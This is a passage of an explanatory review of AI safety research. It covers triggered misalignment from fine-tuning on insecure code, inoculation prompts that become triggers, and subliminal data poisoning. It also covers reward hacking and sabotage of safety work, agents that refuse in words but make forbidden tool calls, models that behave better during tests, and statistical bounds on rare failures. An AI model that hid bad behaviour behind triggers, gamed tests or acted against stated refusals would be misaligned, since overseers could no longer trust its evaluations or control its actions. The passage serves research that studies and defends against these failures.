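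Raising the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's training data from 20% to 90% increased its misalignment rate under the coding prompt only from 22.3% to 25.0%. Over that range, the good examples made little difference to misalignment under that prompt. On some questions, misalignment fell as the share of insecure code rose.

The second remedy was to train on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 helpful, honest and harmless chat answers. After training on all 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Under the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions.

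This result is also evidence that safe behaviour carries over. The misalignment rate was 0.41%, or about ten answers in 2,400, compared with 25.0% under the same prompt for models trained on the 90% mix. Chat examples with no coding prompt had therefore removed nearly all the misalignment that the prompt could trigger, though the original model's rate was 0%.

### Inoculation prompts as triggers

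In the third remedy, inoculation prompting, the training prompts include an added instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable. The model can then learn the behaviour as a response to that instruction, and developers hope it will behave well once they remove the instruction.

Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models then gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one with an instruction to be truth-seeking. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

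In a second test, researchers trained models on 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without an inoculation prompt during training, the models called themselves Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in the distinctive format of the 90 examples. Training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" nearly eliminated this in nine of ten models when they were tested without a system prompt. When the researchers tested them with the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

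Some instructions with the opposite meaning, such as one never to adopt unexpected characters, also triggered the persona. Results varied greatly between training runs. Under a prompt to be funny when roleplaying, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did 90% of the time. A different inoculation prompt, about answering personal questions as a well-known person might, produced a much narrower trigger. A tester who does not know the training data is unlikely to guess such cues, which is one reason to search for them automatically.

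Explaining the bad behaviour in varied words did not reliably prevent the problem either. In one dataset, users ask for insecure code for teaching purposes, and earlier tests had found no broad misalignment in models trained on it. When Dubiński and colleagues added a similar teaching explanation to the test questions, the misalignment rate averaged 7.1% for GPT-4.1 and 0.3% for GPT-4o.

#### Training on the model's own answers and on reasoning

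Two changes to the training data reduced conditional misalignment. The first was on-policy training, in which a model learns from responses it wrote itself. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and truthful, helpful responses to everything else. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on wrong answers written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by Qwen3-32B.

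With the inoculation prompt present at test time, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to general questions were misaligned after training on its own responses (on-policy training), compared with 21.6% after training on Qwen's. After on-policy training, GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment under similar or opposite prompts. On-policy training also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

The second change was to include reasoning in the training data. DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on wrong answers that Qwen had written after reasoning about the instruction. Under the inoculation prompt, 3.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run on answers written without reasoning.

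Most of this improvement may not have come from the reasoning text. Training on only the final answers, with the reasoning deleted, was enough to lower the rate to 6.3%. The researchers suggest that the empty markers left around the deleted reasoning may have had some effect. Qwen had also reasoned before writing the answers, which could have changed them.

### How good examples can strengthen a trigger

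Good examples can confine bad behaviour to one context, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) also reports cases in which bad examples had little effect until the researchers added good ones.

In one experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier work had shown that a model can pass on a trait to a copy of itself through unrelated data. A copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, a copy trained on the combined set answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training on only the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

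Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. It has one feature for the task, which is continuing a list of numbers, and one for the trigger, which is the name. There are n_p poisoned examples with both features and n_c clean examples with only the task. If the clean tasks closely match the poisoned ones, training minimises

n_p(w_task + w_trig − 1)² + (a + n_c)·w_task² + c·w_trig²

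The weights w_task and w_trig measure how much of the trait the model associates with each feature. The first term is zero when the two weights fully account for the trait in the poisoned examples. The constants a and c represent a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. The researchers assume that c is much larger than a, because a name is a small feature and needs a larger weight to have the same effect. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

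w_trig = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

A chat message that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the trait appears there in proportion to w_trig. The table uses the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 poisoned examples.

| Clean examples | Weight on the task | Weight on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
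| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean examples, the penalty favours the task as the explanation for the trait, so the trait stays out of ordinary chat. Clean examples rule out the task, leaving the trigger as the explanation. This simplified model does not explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes taught the trait without any clean data.

The same thing happened in an image classifier. Clarke and colleagues trained it on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, labelled as 7 if they had a white patch in the corner, and on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. This training included no patched images of 5, 6, 8 or 9, but the classifier labelled 9.8% of such images as 7 when tested.

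Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch raised this rate to 60.5%. The training data then covered three of the four combinations of digit group and patch, but the model behaved much worse on the fourth. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch instead lowered the rate to 6.2%. Better coverage of one combination can therefore make behaviour on another less safe, depending on which explanations the new examples rule out.

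The effect on misalignment in language models was smaller. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking (exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing it properly) under an inoculation prompt. With only these examples, 6.7% of answers to general questions were misaligned under that prompt, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When four-fifths of the data were good answers to similar tasks under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the inoculation prompt and 4.5% under the normal one. These figures come from the point in each training run when misalignment under the inoculation prompt peaked, so they may overstate the final difference.

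Ordinary safety training could create such a contrast by accident. Suppose a model's chat data involve no tools and contain many refusals, while its tool-use data consist almost entirely of completed tasks. The model could then learn to refuse mainly when it has no tools.

### From chat to tools

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a gap of this kind in 2025, in a training process close to the one used for commercial models. Their models learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning and began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chat-style prompts then reduced misalignment on chat-style tests to zero. But up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on some tests of agentic tasks, in which a model acts over several steps with tools.

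Inoculation prompting worked better in that setting. Dubiński and colleagues report that it reduced misalignment by 75 to 90%, and that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude models. The Anthropic researchers used the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them, and the responses included reasoning. When they instead rewrote the prompts after the responses had been generated and fine-tuned on the edited data, misalignment remained, especially on agentic tests. Their tests did not include the inoculation prompt, so the prompt could still trigger misalignment.

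In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) compared what models wrote with what they did. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated jobs in six regulated fields such as law and pharmaceuticals. The test requests asked for sensitive data, often with a trick to get around the model's safety training. Any attempt to fetch forbidden data counted as a violation.

Even when the system prompt told models to check that each action was authorised, they refused in words but had made a forbidden tool call in 219 trials, about 5% of the total. Almost half of these trials involved legal work. Under a prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7.2%.

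The mismatch may be less of a contradiction because the scoring uses the model's final message, after the tool calls have ended, and counts a refusal as safe only if it reveals no personal data. Some models may have fetched the records, recognised what they were and declined to pass them on. Opening the records is still a violation if the model should not have done so, even though the user didn't receive them.

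The models also differed in how often they used tools. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of trials, compared with 21% to 33% for the others. Among trials with at least one tool call, that share was 11% to 24% across all six models. The results show that safe text does not guarantee safe actions. They can't show that missing tool-use examples were the cause, because Cartagena and Teixeira tested finished models and did not vary their training.

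### Why safe ways of acting may be harder to generalise

An agent can learn to do new tasks without learning to do them safely. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) that this problem is partly inherent to safety, because the safe way to do a task can depend on the task in a more complicated way than the unsafe way does. For example, a drone that flies straight to its target needs to change direction only slightly when the target moves by a metre. If the drone must avoid a forbidden area, the same move can switch the best route from the left side of the area to the right.

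They make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, which measures how quickly a function's output can change with its input:

Lip(K) = the largest value of ‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Here Q describes a task and K(Q) is the best controller for it, where a controller is a rule that chooses an action from the current state. Suppose an agent has learned the best controller for one task, and a new task is 0.1 away. The best controller for the new task can differ from the learned one by at most 0.2 if the Lipschitz constant is 2, but by up to 2 if the constant is 20, so the learned controller is then less informative about the new one.

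The theorem concerns a linear system whose state changes according to

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

where x is the state, u the agent's action and w a disturbance. The task sets the cost of different states, and another matrix, R, sets the cost of actions. The ordinary controller K_unsafe gives the best average result under random disturbances. The safe controller K_safe gives the best result against the worst disturbance within a fixed limit. Under three technical conditions, Slutzky and colleagues prove that

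Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] · Lip(K_unsafe)

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely certain extremes of A, B and R line up. In a one-dimensional system α is 1, and if B and R are also 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). With ‖A‖ = 0.02, the safe controller's constant is at least 8.3 times the ordinary controller's. With ‖A‖ = 0.2, the factor is 0.83, so the theorem does not show that the safe controller is harder to learn. In the researchers' simulations, however, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the technical conditions did not hold.

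They then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In one experiment, a small neural network flew a simulated quadcopter to different targets. The safe teachers either avoided forbidden areas or coped with forces that disturbed the flight. In another, a Llama 3.2 model with one billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2 on customer-records tasks in a simulated browser. The safe version of GPT-5.2 received written safety requirements, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The table shows how far each agent departed from its teacher, in units that differ between settings.

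| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | safe | 2.16 | 4,018 |
| Linear system | unsafe | 1.36 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter | safe, avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | safe, handles disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | unsafe | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Customer records | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records | unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

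In each setting, the difference between safe and unsafe teachers was much larger on new tasks than on training tasks. This gap was much smaller for customer records, the setting closest to ordinary use of language models, than in the simulations. The quadcopter agent with the unsafe teacher also did about 75 times worse on new targets, so much of its difficulty was unrelated to safety. The measure counts every departure from the teacher, including harmless ones, so it is not a violation rate.

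The theory covers disturbances but not forbidden areas, and it uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for the difficulty of generalising. It applies best where safety means doing each task differently. Refusing a forged prescription requires much the same judgement in English and in Turkish, so the theory gives less reason to expect a failure to generalise from one language to the other.

### Inputs that are harmful only together

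Two inputs can each be harmless but unsafe together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, a test set of such image and text pairs. In one pair, the text asks how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands, and the picture suggests she may not be able to use both. A safety dataset could contain many harmful texts and images without containing a pair like this.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies text that is harmless alone but becomes harmful when paired with an image. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely 98.3% of the time when the text stated the harm and 53.3% of the time when the harm depended on the image. In 37% of 200 failures examined, the model ignored the risky part of the image, and in the other 63% it responded to that part without recognising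 the danger.

The model's internal activity supports the second explanation. When the researchers kept an unsafe image and the intent the same but reworded the harmful text to be harmless, the model's representation of the meaning stayed similar while its tendency to refuse fell. They then took a direction in the model's activity from cases with harmful text and refined it. Adding this direction during the SIUO test reduced unsafe responses from 46.7% to 19.8%. The model therefore already had a safety response that could help with many of these image-text pairs, but the pairs did not trigger it.

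Results on another test set, HoliSafe, are harder to interpret. Qwen3-VL-8B responded unsafely to 57% of pairs that were harmful only when image and text were combined, compared with 33% of pairs with harmful text and a safe image. Part of this gap may come from the wording of the requests rather than from the combination of image and text. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) found that the request text alone often reveals whether a HoliSafe pair is safe. One model's text-only score separated jointly harmful pairs from safe ones with an AUROC of 0.914, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

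Training a separate detector may not solve the problem. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (2026) reports that training on labelled pairs substantially improves detection of similar pairs but transfers poorly to other kinds of harm.

The problem also occurs in text alone. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* that two safety-tuned models gave unsafe answers in 18% and 42% of cases where they had to infer the harm from separate pieces of text, although both were fully safe on direct harmful requests. Models combined harmless information accurately in a similar test, so poor comprehension alone probably doesn't explain the failures. More reasoning before the answer reduced the failures but did not eliminate them.

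### Good behaviour that spreads across subjects

The best evidence that good behaviour can spread comes from OpenAI's *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The conversations covered 12 subjects, including law, education and health. A comparison model received the same amount of training with only the standard data.

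The researchers tested both models on 53 evaluations developed separately from the training conversations. The model with the new data did better on 44 of them, and the average improvement was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant. One improvement was on a test of deceptive tool use, although the new data did not explicitly train good behaviour with tools.

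To test transfer between subjects, they trained another model on new conversations that were all about health. The other 95% of its data was the same as the comparison model's. It did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, by an average of 11.3 points. Fourteen of the improvements and one decline were statistically significant. The table gives four of the results on a scale where 1 is best.

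| Evaluation outside health | Standard training | With health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but the other three are significant. The coding result is striking because neither the subject nor the form of cheating resembles a conversation about health. A model trained without any of the new health and science conversations improved on health evaluations, so transfer also occurred in the other direction.

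#### Alternative explanations

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the conversations alone caused the improvement. They trained a model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten selected evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The improvement therefore depended on the reward, not just on extra exposure to difficult situations.

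More frequent refusals explain at most part of the change. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. When the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A model might also learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Sixteen evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the trained model did better on 14 of them. The average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 points for the full set. The improvement is therefore unlikely to be only an effect of artificial tests, but the real-world benefit may be smaller than the full-set average.

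To test whether the good behaviour lasted, the researchers fine-tuned the model further on bad medical advice. Its score for avoiding general misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not gone through reinforcement learning. On HealthBench, a health test close to the harmful data, the two models' scores fell by similar amounts, 0.31 and 0.35 respectively. Because the comparison model had no reinforcement learning at all, the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the new conversations.

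These experiments left subjects out of only the added 5% of the data. The standard data could still have taught the model a great deal about code, tools and how to behave well with both. The health-only result therefore shows that health conversations can improve a broadly trained model's behaviour elsewhere, but not what would happen in a context that no stage of training had covered.

### What could explain the different results?

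The training data in the fish and insecure-code experiments contain good behaviour in one context and bad behaviour in another, so a model fits the data better if it behaves differently in the two contexts. The OpenAI conversations, by contrast, reward good behaviour, and nothing in the paper suggests that the rest of the data systematically rewarded the opposite. A general tendency towards honesty can then fit all the training data. This is consistent with Turner and colleagues' earlier finding that a model learns a general rule more easily than a narrow one unless something, such as a KL penalty on other subjects, keeps what it learns narrow.

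If this explanation is right, a developer should worry less about a context that is missing from safety training and more about one where other training rewards unsafe behaviour. The Anthropic result fits, because the models had learned to reward hack before their chat-style safety training. The explanation is harder to apply to *Mind the GAP* or the tests with images, because the training data of the models tested are mostly unknown.

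Whether safe behaviour carries over may also depend on the kind of behaviour. Honesty about a medical source has a lot in common with honesty about a coding test, and Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that many of their evaluations depend on a few shared tendencies. The customer-records agent had to learn which warning each task required, and a general tendency to be careful would not have taught it that. In the image tests, a tendency to refuse can help only if the model also detects how two harmless inputs combine.

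OpenAI also used reinforcement learning on a capable model's own responses, while most of the contrary experiments fine-tuned models, sometimes small ones, on responses written in advance. The improvement from on-policy training in GPT-4.1 suggests that this could explain some of the difference in results. It can't be the whole explanation, since the Anthropic models kept much of their misalignment on agentic tests after safety training that also used reinforcement learning.

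Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Suppose a model breaks a constraint 10% of the time in each of 100 equally common contexts. If training cuts the rate to 1% in 99 of them and leaves the last unchanged, the overall rate falls from 10% to 1.09%. OpenAI's evaluations could detect this improvement but would miss the remaining problem unless one of them tested that context. Dubiński and colleagues knew which cues to test because they had built the training data.

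Combining the two designs could separate these explanations. Researchers could train a model on OpenAI's health conversations and a small set of coding examples that reward cheating under a recognisable prompt, then test it with and without that prompt. If the health training reduced cheating equally in both cases, it would have changed a general tendency. If it reduced cheating only without the prompt, the good behaviour would have generalised widely, but not to the one context where the training data rewarded cheating.

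## What can be guaranteed for a combination that is rare in the data?

A model's overall violation rate limits how often the model can violate the constraint in any one combination. The limit weakens as the combination becomes rarer, and if the combination is rare enough, the model could do so every time it occurs.

### From the overall rate to one combination

Let e be the overall violation rate, p the frequency of a combination, and e_c the violation rate within it. Violations in this combination make up a share p·e_c of all cases. That share can't exceed e, the share of all cases that are violations, so

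e_c ≤ e/p

The table gives the limit for a model that breaks a constraint in one case in 1,000 overall.

| Frequency of the combination | Highest possible violation rate within it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

The overall violation rate alone can't support a stronger claim, because all of a model's violations might fall in one combination. To guarantee a rate of at most 5% in every combination that makes up at least 10% of cases, a developer needs an overall rate of at most 0.5%. The same guarantee for combinations as rare as one case in 100,000 requires an overall rate of at most five in 10 million.

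Both e and p must refer to the same distribution. Suppose a model breaks the constraint in 0.01% of test cases, and a combination makes up 0.01% of test cases but 5% of real use. The model could fail every time in that combination, so the violation rate in real use would be at least 5%, which is 500 times the measured rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the general point that a clean test result puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking the test and deployment distributions.

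### What a small average KL permits

The same step works for any quantity that is never negative, including KL divergence. If the average divergence from the reference model is B, the average within a combination of frequency p can be as high as B/p. A limit of 0.1 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) on the overall average therefore allows an average of up to 100 nats within a combination of frequency 0.001.

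If a model always gives the same response, its divergence from the reference model is −log q, where q is the reference model's probability of that response. With a divergence of 100 nats, the model could always give a response that has a probability of e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44, under the reference model.

Much smaller changes can be dangerous. Suppose the reference model refuses a kind of request 99% of the time and the trained model always complies. Counting only "refuse" and "comply" as outcomes, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the combination has a frequency of 0.001, this adds 0.0046 nats to the average, less than 5% of the 0.1-nat allowance. The full allowance would allow the same reversal on about 2.2% of all prompts.

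### How many clean tests a claim needs

So far e has been a known number, but developers have to estimate it from tests. If a combination has a frequency of 0.00001, a million random tests will contain about ten cases of it. Suppose the model behaves well in all ten. If its true violation rate in the combination is u, the probability of n clean results in n independent tests is (1 − u)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of u at which this probability falls to 5%:

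(1 − u)^n = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 10, the bound is about 26%. For larger n, it is close to 3/n.

| Clean cases of the combination | 95% upper bound on its violation rate | Random tests needed to find that many cases, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 million |
| 59 | 5% | 5.9 million |
| 299 | 1% | 29.9 million |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 299.5 million |

A developer who can write test cases that contain the combination needs only 299 of them for the 1% bound, instead of about 30 million random draws. The developer must also know which combination to test and produce cases that resemble the ones users will send. Random testing becomes impractical for very small failure rates even when every test contains the combination. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes roughly three billion runs without a failure.

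The e/p bound gives nearly the same answer for ten cases. If all million random tests are clean, the 95% upper bound on the overall error rate is about three in a million. Dividing that by the combination's frequency, 0.00001, gives 30%. This is slightly weaker than the 26% bound, but it holds simultaneously for every combination at least that common, including ones nobody has thought of.

A developer who tests many combinations separately must correct for the chance that some pass by luck. If 1,000 combinations each have a true violation rate of just over 1%, about 50 of them will pass 299 tests by chance. To keep the chance of even one such pass at 5%, the developer needs 986 cases without a violation for each combination. With a million combinations, the developer needs 1,673 for each. The number of cases per combination grows slowly, but the total still grows with the number of combinations.

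These figures assume independent tests, and safety prompts often share templates. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 299 tests then carry about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. Kaur cautions that putting the smaller number into the formula is only an approximation.

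A test that finds no harmful outputs can still be strong evidence against common failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the results were independent, a model with a 1% harm rate would pass all of them only about 0.5% of the time, and a model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass 59% of the time. Kaur therefore recommends that developers who observe no harmful outputs also report the upper bound on the harm rate and the harm rates their tests could have detected.

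The bound also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model that recognises tests and behaves better during them can pass any number of them. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies multi-step agents, warns that its certificates depend on modelling assumptions and on assumptions about carrying results over to new conditions, neither of which the audits test.

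### What constrained learning guarantees

Adding a penalty to training doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The usual theory of generalization applies to the sum of the task loss and the penalty, and that sum can be low despite a large violation if the task loss is low enough.

*Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) treats requirements as limits instead of penalties. Training minimises the task loss among models that satisfy every limit. An average limit caps the mean violation over a distribution, while a pointwise limit must hold for every input, except possibly on a set of probability zero. Each requirement can have its own distribution.

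Given enough examples from every distribution, a suitable learning method returns a model that, with probability 1 − δ, meets three conditions:

- its task loss is within ε of the best possible under the limits
- its average violations exceed their limits by at most ε
- it satisfies each pointwise limit except on inputs with total probability at most ε.

The number of examples needed from each distribution is proportional to

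(d + log(1/δ))/ε²

where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a class of models can fit. Chamon and Ribeiro prove that any class of models that is learnable without constraints is also learnable with them, under mild conditions on the losses.

For a rare combination, ε plays the role of e. If ε is 0.001, every case of a combination with frequency 0.00001 can fall within the permitted exceptions. Lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.00001 multiplies the number of examples in the formula by a million.

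The guarantee applies only to the requirement's own distribution, so a developer can write a separate requirement for harmful Turkish requests with tools and collect examples of that combination alone. Exceptions are then limited to a share ε of those requests, however rare the combination is among all requests. The developer still has to collect as many examples as the formula requires, and for a large network d can be so large that the formula has little practical use.

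Training also has to find a model that satisfies the constraints, which can be hard for neural networks. Chamon and Ribeiro therefore use a method that gives each constraint an adjustable weight, or multiplier, and increases it while the model violates that constraint. They show that, under further conditions, this can reduce task performance somewhat without weakening the guarantee on the constraints.

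#### When rare inputs determine the answer

Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) study pointwise limits in more detail in *Everywhere Learning*. They point out that a model can satisfy several average limits without meeting all the requirements together in any region of inputs. For example, it might answer too many harmful requests in Turkish and refuse too many harmless ones in English.

They also show why a model with few exceptions isn't always close to the right answer. Suppose inputs x lie between 0 and 1, and the goal of training is to find the largest θ that is no greater than any x that can occur. If values arbitrarily close to 0 can occur, the right answer is θ = 0. But training uses only a sample, so it sets θ to the smallest x in that sample.

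If small values are so rare that the share of inputs below x is about e^(−1/x), the smallest of a million samples is typically about 0.07, compared with about 0.000001 when all values are equally likely. A million times more data only halves the 0.07. With the original million samples, the learned θ breaks the limit on roughly one input in a million, yet it is still far from the correct answer.

Rare inputs are difficult because the multiplier at each input equals the input's influence on the best solution divided by the probability of sampling that input. An influential but rare input therefore needs a very large multiplier. Boero and colleagues cap the multipliers, which makes learning from a sample more reliable but lets the model break some constraints.

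One test of the capped method used a classifier that predicts whether a group of AI agents will solve a coding task. The data came from two sets of programming problems, with far fewer examples from HumanEval than from MBPP. Compared with ordinary training, the capped method improved accuracy on HumanEval by 10.0% and lowered it on MBPP by 0.7%. This result applies to a source that was under-represented in training but still had enough examples for the constraints to act on.

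### Why a guarantee for every input is impossible

A stronger guarantee would hold for each input separately, so that accuracy on common combinations could not make up for errors on rare ones. Statisticians have studied this goal for prediction intervals. For example, a doctor might tell a patient that a drug will lower their blood pressure by 10 to 15 units, using a method whose intervals contain the true result for 95% of patients. The intervals could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients.

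*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee that its intervals will contain the true outcome for 95% of each kind of patient. If patients' features vary continuously, any method that provides this guarantee for every possible distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length. A finite sample almost never contains a patient with exactly the same features as a new one, so the sample guarantees nothing about the new patient unless we assume that similar patients respond similarly.

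A developer faces much the same problem with prompts. Text is not continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply exactly, but almost every long prompt is unique. The developer can run the model many times on a prompt they have. However, to predict its results on any other prompt, they need an assumption about how results on different prompts are related, such as one based on the model's structure.

Barber and colleagues then weaken the goal. They ask for 95% accuracy in every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A method can achieve this by using the e/p bound to choose its overall accuracy. With δ = 10%, intervals that are right 99.5% of the time overall are right at least 95% of the time in every such group. These intervals can be very wide, but they prove that no method can do substantially better.

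The goal is so demanding because it includes groups that someone defines after seeing the classifier's mistakes. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) note in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

### Guarantees for groups chosen in advance

More can be guaranteed if the developer lists the groups first. In one method from Barber and colleagues, the software uses set-aside data to calculate how wide the intervals must be for each group that is common enough. A new patient who belongs to several groups, such as "under 25" and "has diabetes", receives the widest of those groups' intervals. The guarantee holds for any list of groups, but the intervals are close to the best of their kind only if the list is simple compared with the amount of data.

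This condition requires the VC dimension of the list of groups to be well below δn/log²(n), where n is the number of examples set aside. With a million examples and groups as rare as one in 100,000, δn is 10 and the expression is about 0.05. Even the simplest list in the theorem has a VC dimension of 1, so, ignoring constants, the result doesn't apply.

Multicalibration gives a similar guarantee for predicted probabilities. A predictor is calibrated if about 20% of the cases to which it assigns a 20% risk turn out badly, and likewise for other risk levels. It is multicalibrated if this is also approximately true within each group on a list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that any collection of large groups has a multicalibrated predictor that is only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups.

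Later work calculates how much data this takes. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) gives a sufficient number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 1,000 groups to a million only doubles that part of the requirement. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound that holds even for a small family of groups, so high accuracy can take many examples even when the list of groups is short.

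A developer could use a multicalibrated predictor to estimate the risk of a violation in each listed group and then block or review the riskiest requests. The predictor would not make the model itself safer, and its guarantee would not cover groups smaller than the theory requires.

### Safe on each attribute, unsafe at the intersection

A list of groups may contain each attribute but not their combinations. Suppose a developer limits the violation rate to 10% in each language group and 10% with and without tools. All four combinations are equally common, and the model has these violation rates:

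| | No tools | Tools | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Not English | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Both together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Every total meets the limit, but two of the four combinations have twice the permitted rate. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. In their example, a classifier accepts only black men and white women, so it accepts half of each sex and half of each race but no black women.

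Limits on single attributes can still bound the violation rate in a rare intersection. Suppose 1% of requests are in Turkish, 10% involve tools and 0.1% are both. A violation limit of 1% on all requests would allow every request in the intersection to be a violation. But if the same limit applies to Turkish requests, the intersection's violation rate can be at most 10%, because the intersection makes up a tenth of that group. The same limit on requests with tools gives no useful bound, because the intersection is only 1% of that group.

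Kearns and colleagues also found similar violations in real data after applying standard machine-learning methods. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that such violations were pervasive and that common fairness methods often met their limits for single attributes but failed badly for combinations of attributes.

#### How hard it is to find the failing group

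Kearns and colleagues define a fairness limit for every group on a large list. If α is the group's share of the population and β is the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, they require

α · β ≤ γ

With γ = 0.01, a group that makes up 10% of the population can differ by up to 10 percentage points. For a group of 1% or less, the limit allows any difference. The bound is e/p again, with γ in place of e.

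"Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering" proves that finding a group that breaks the limit is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, in which the learner must predict labels somewhat better than chance using rules from a fixed class. In the example with race and sex, knowing only one attribute doesn't help predict the classifier's decision, but someone who guesses that it accepts everyone except black women will be right 75% of the time. Knowing who belongs to a group with an unusual acceptance rate makes the decisions easier to predict, so one can find such a group by searching for a good prediction rule.

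Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm solves this problem in the worst case for groups defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The difficulty comes more from the search than from the amount of data needed. With d attributes, there are about 2^d groups to check, but the number of examples needed to estimate all their rates, weighted by group size, grows only in proportion to d.

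A search can still succeed on a particular dataset despite the worst-case results. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression methods to look for unfairly treated groups in a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes, and trained classifiers that were approximately fair across a very large class of groups. A rare group is harder to find this way because accounting for it improves a prediction rule's accuracy only slightly, even if the model always fails on that group.

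### Forecasting failures that tests are too small to show

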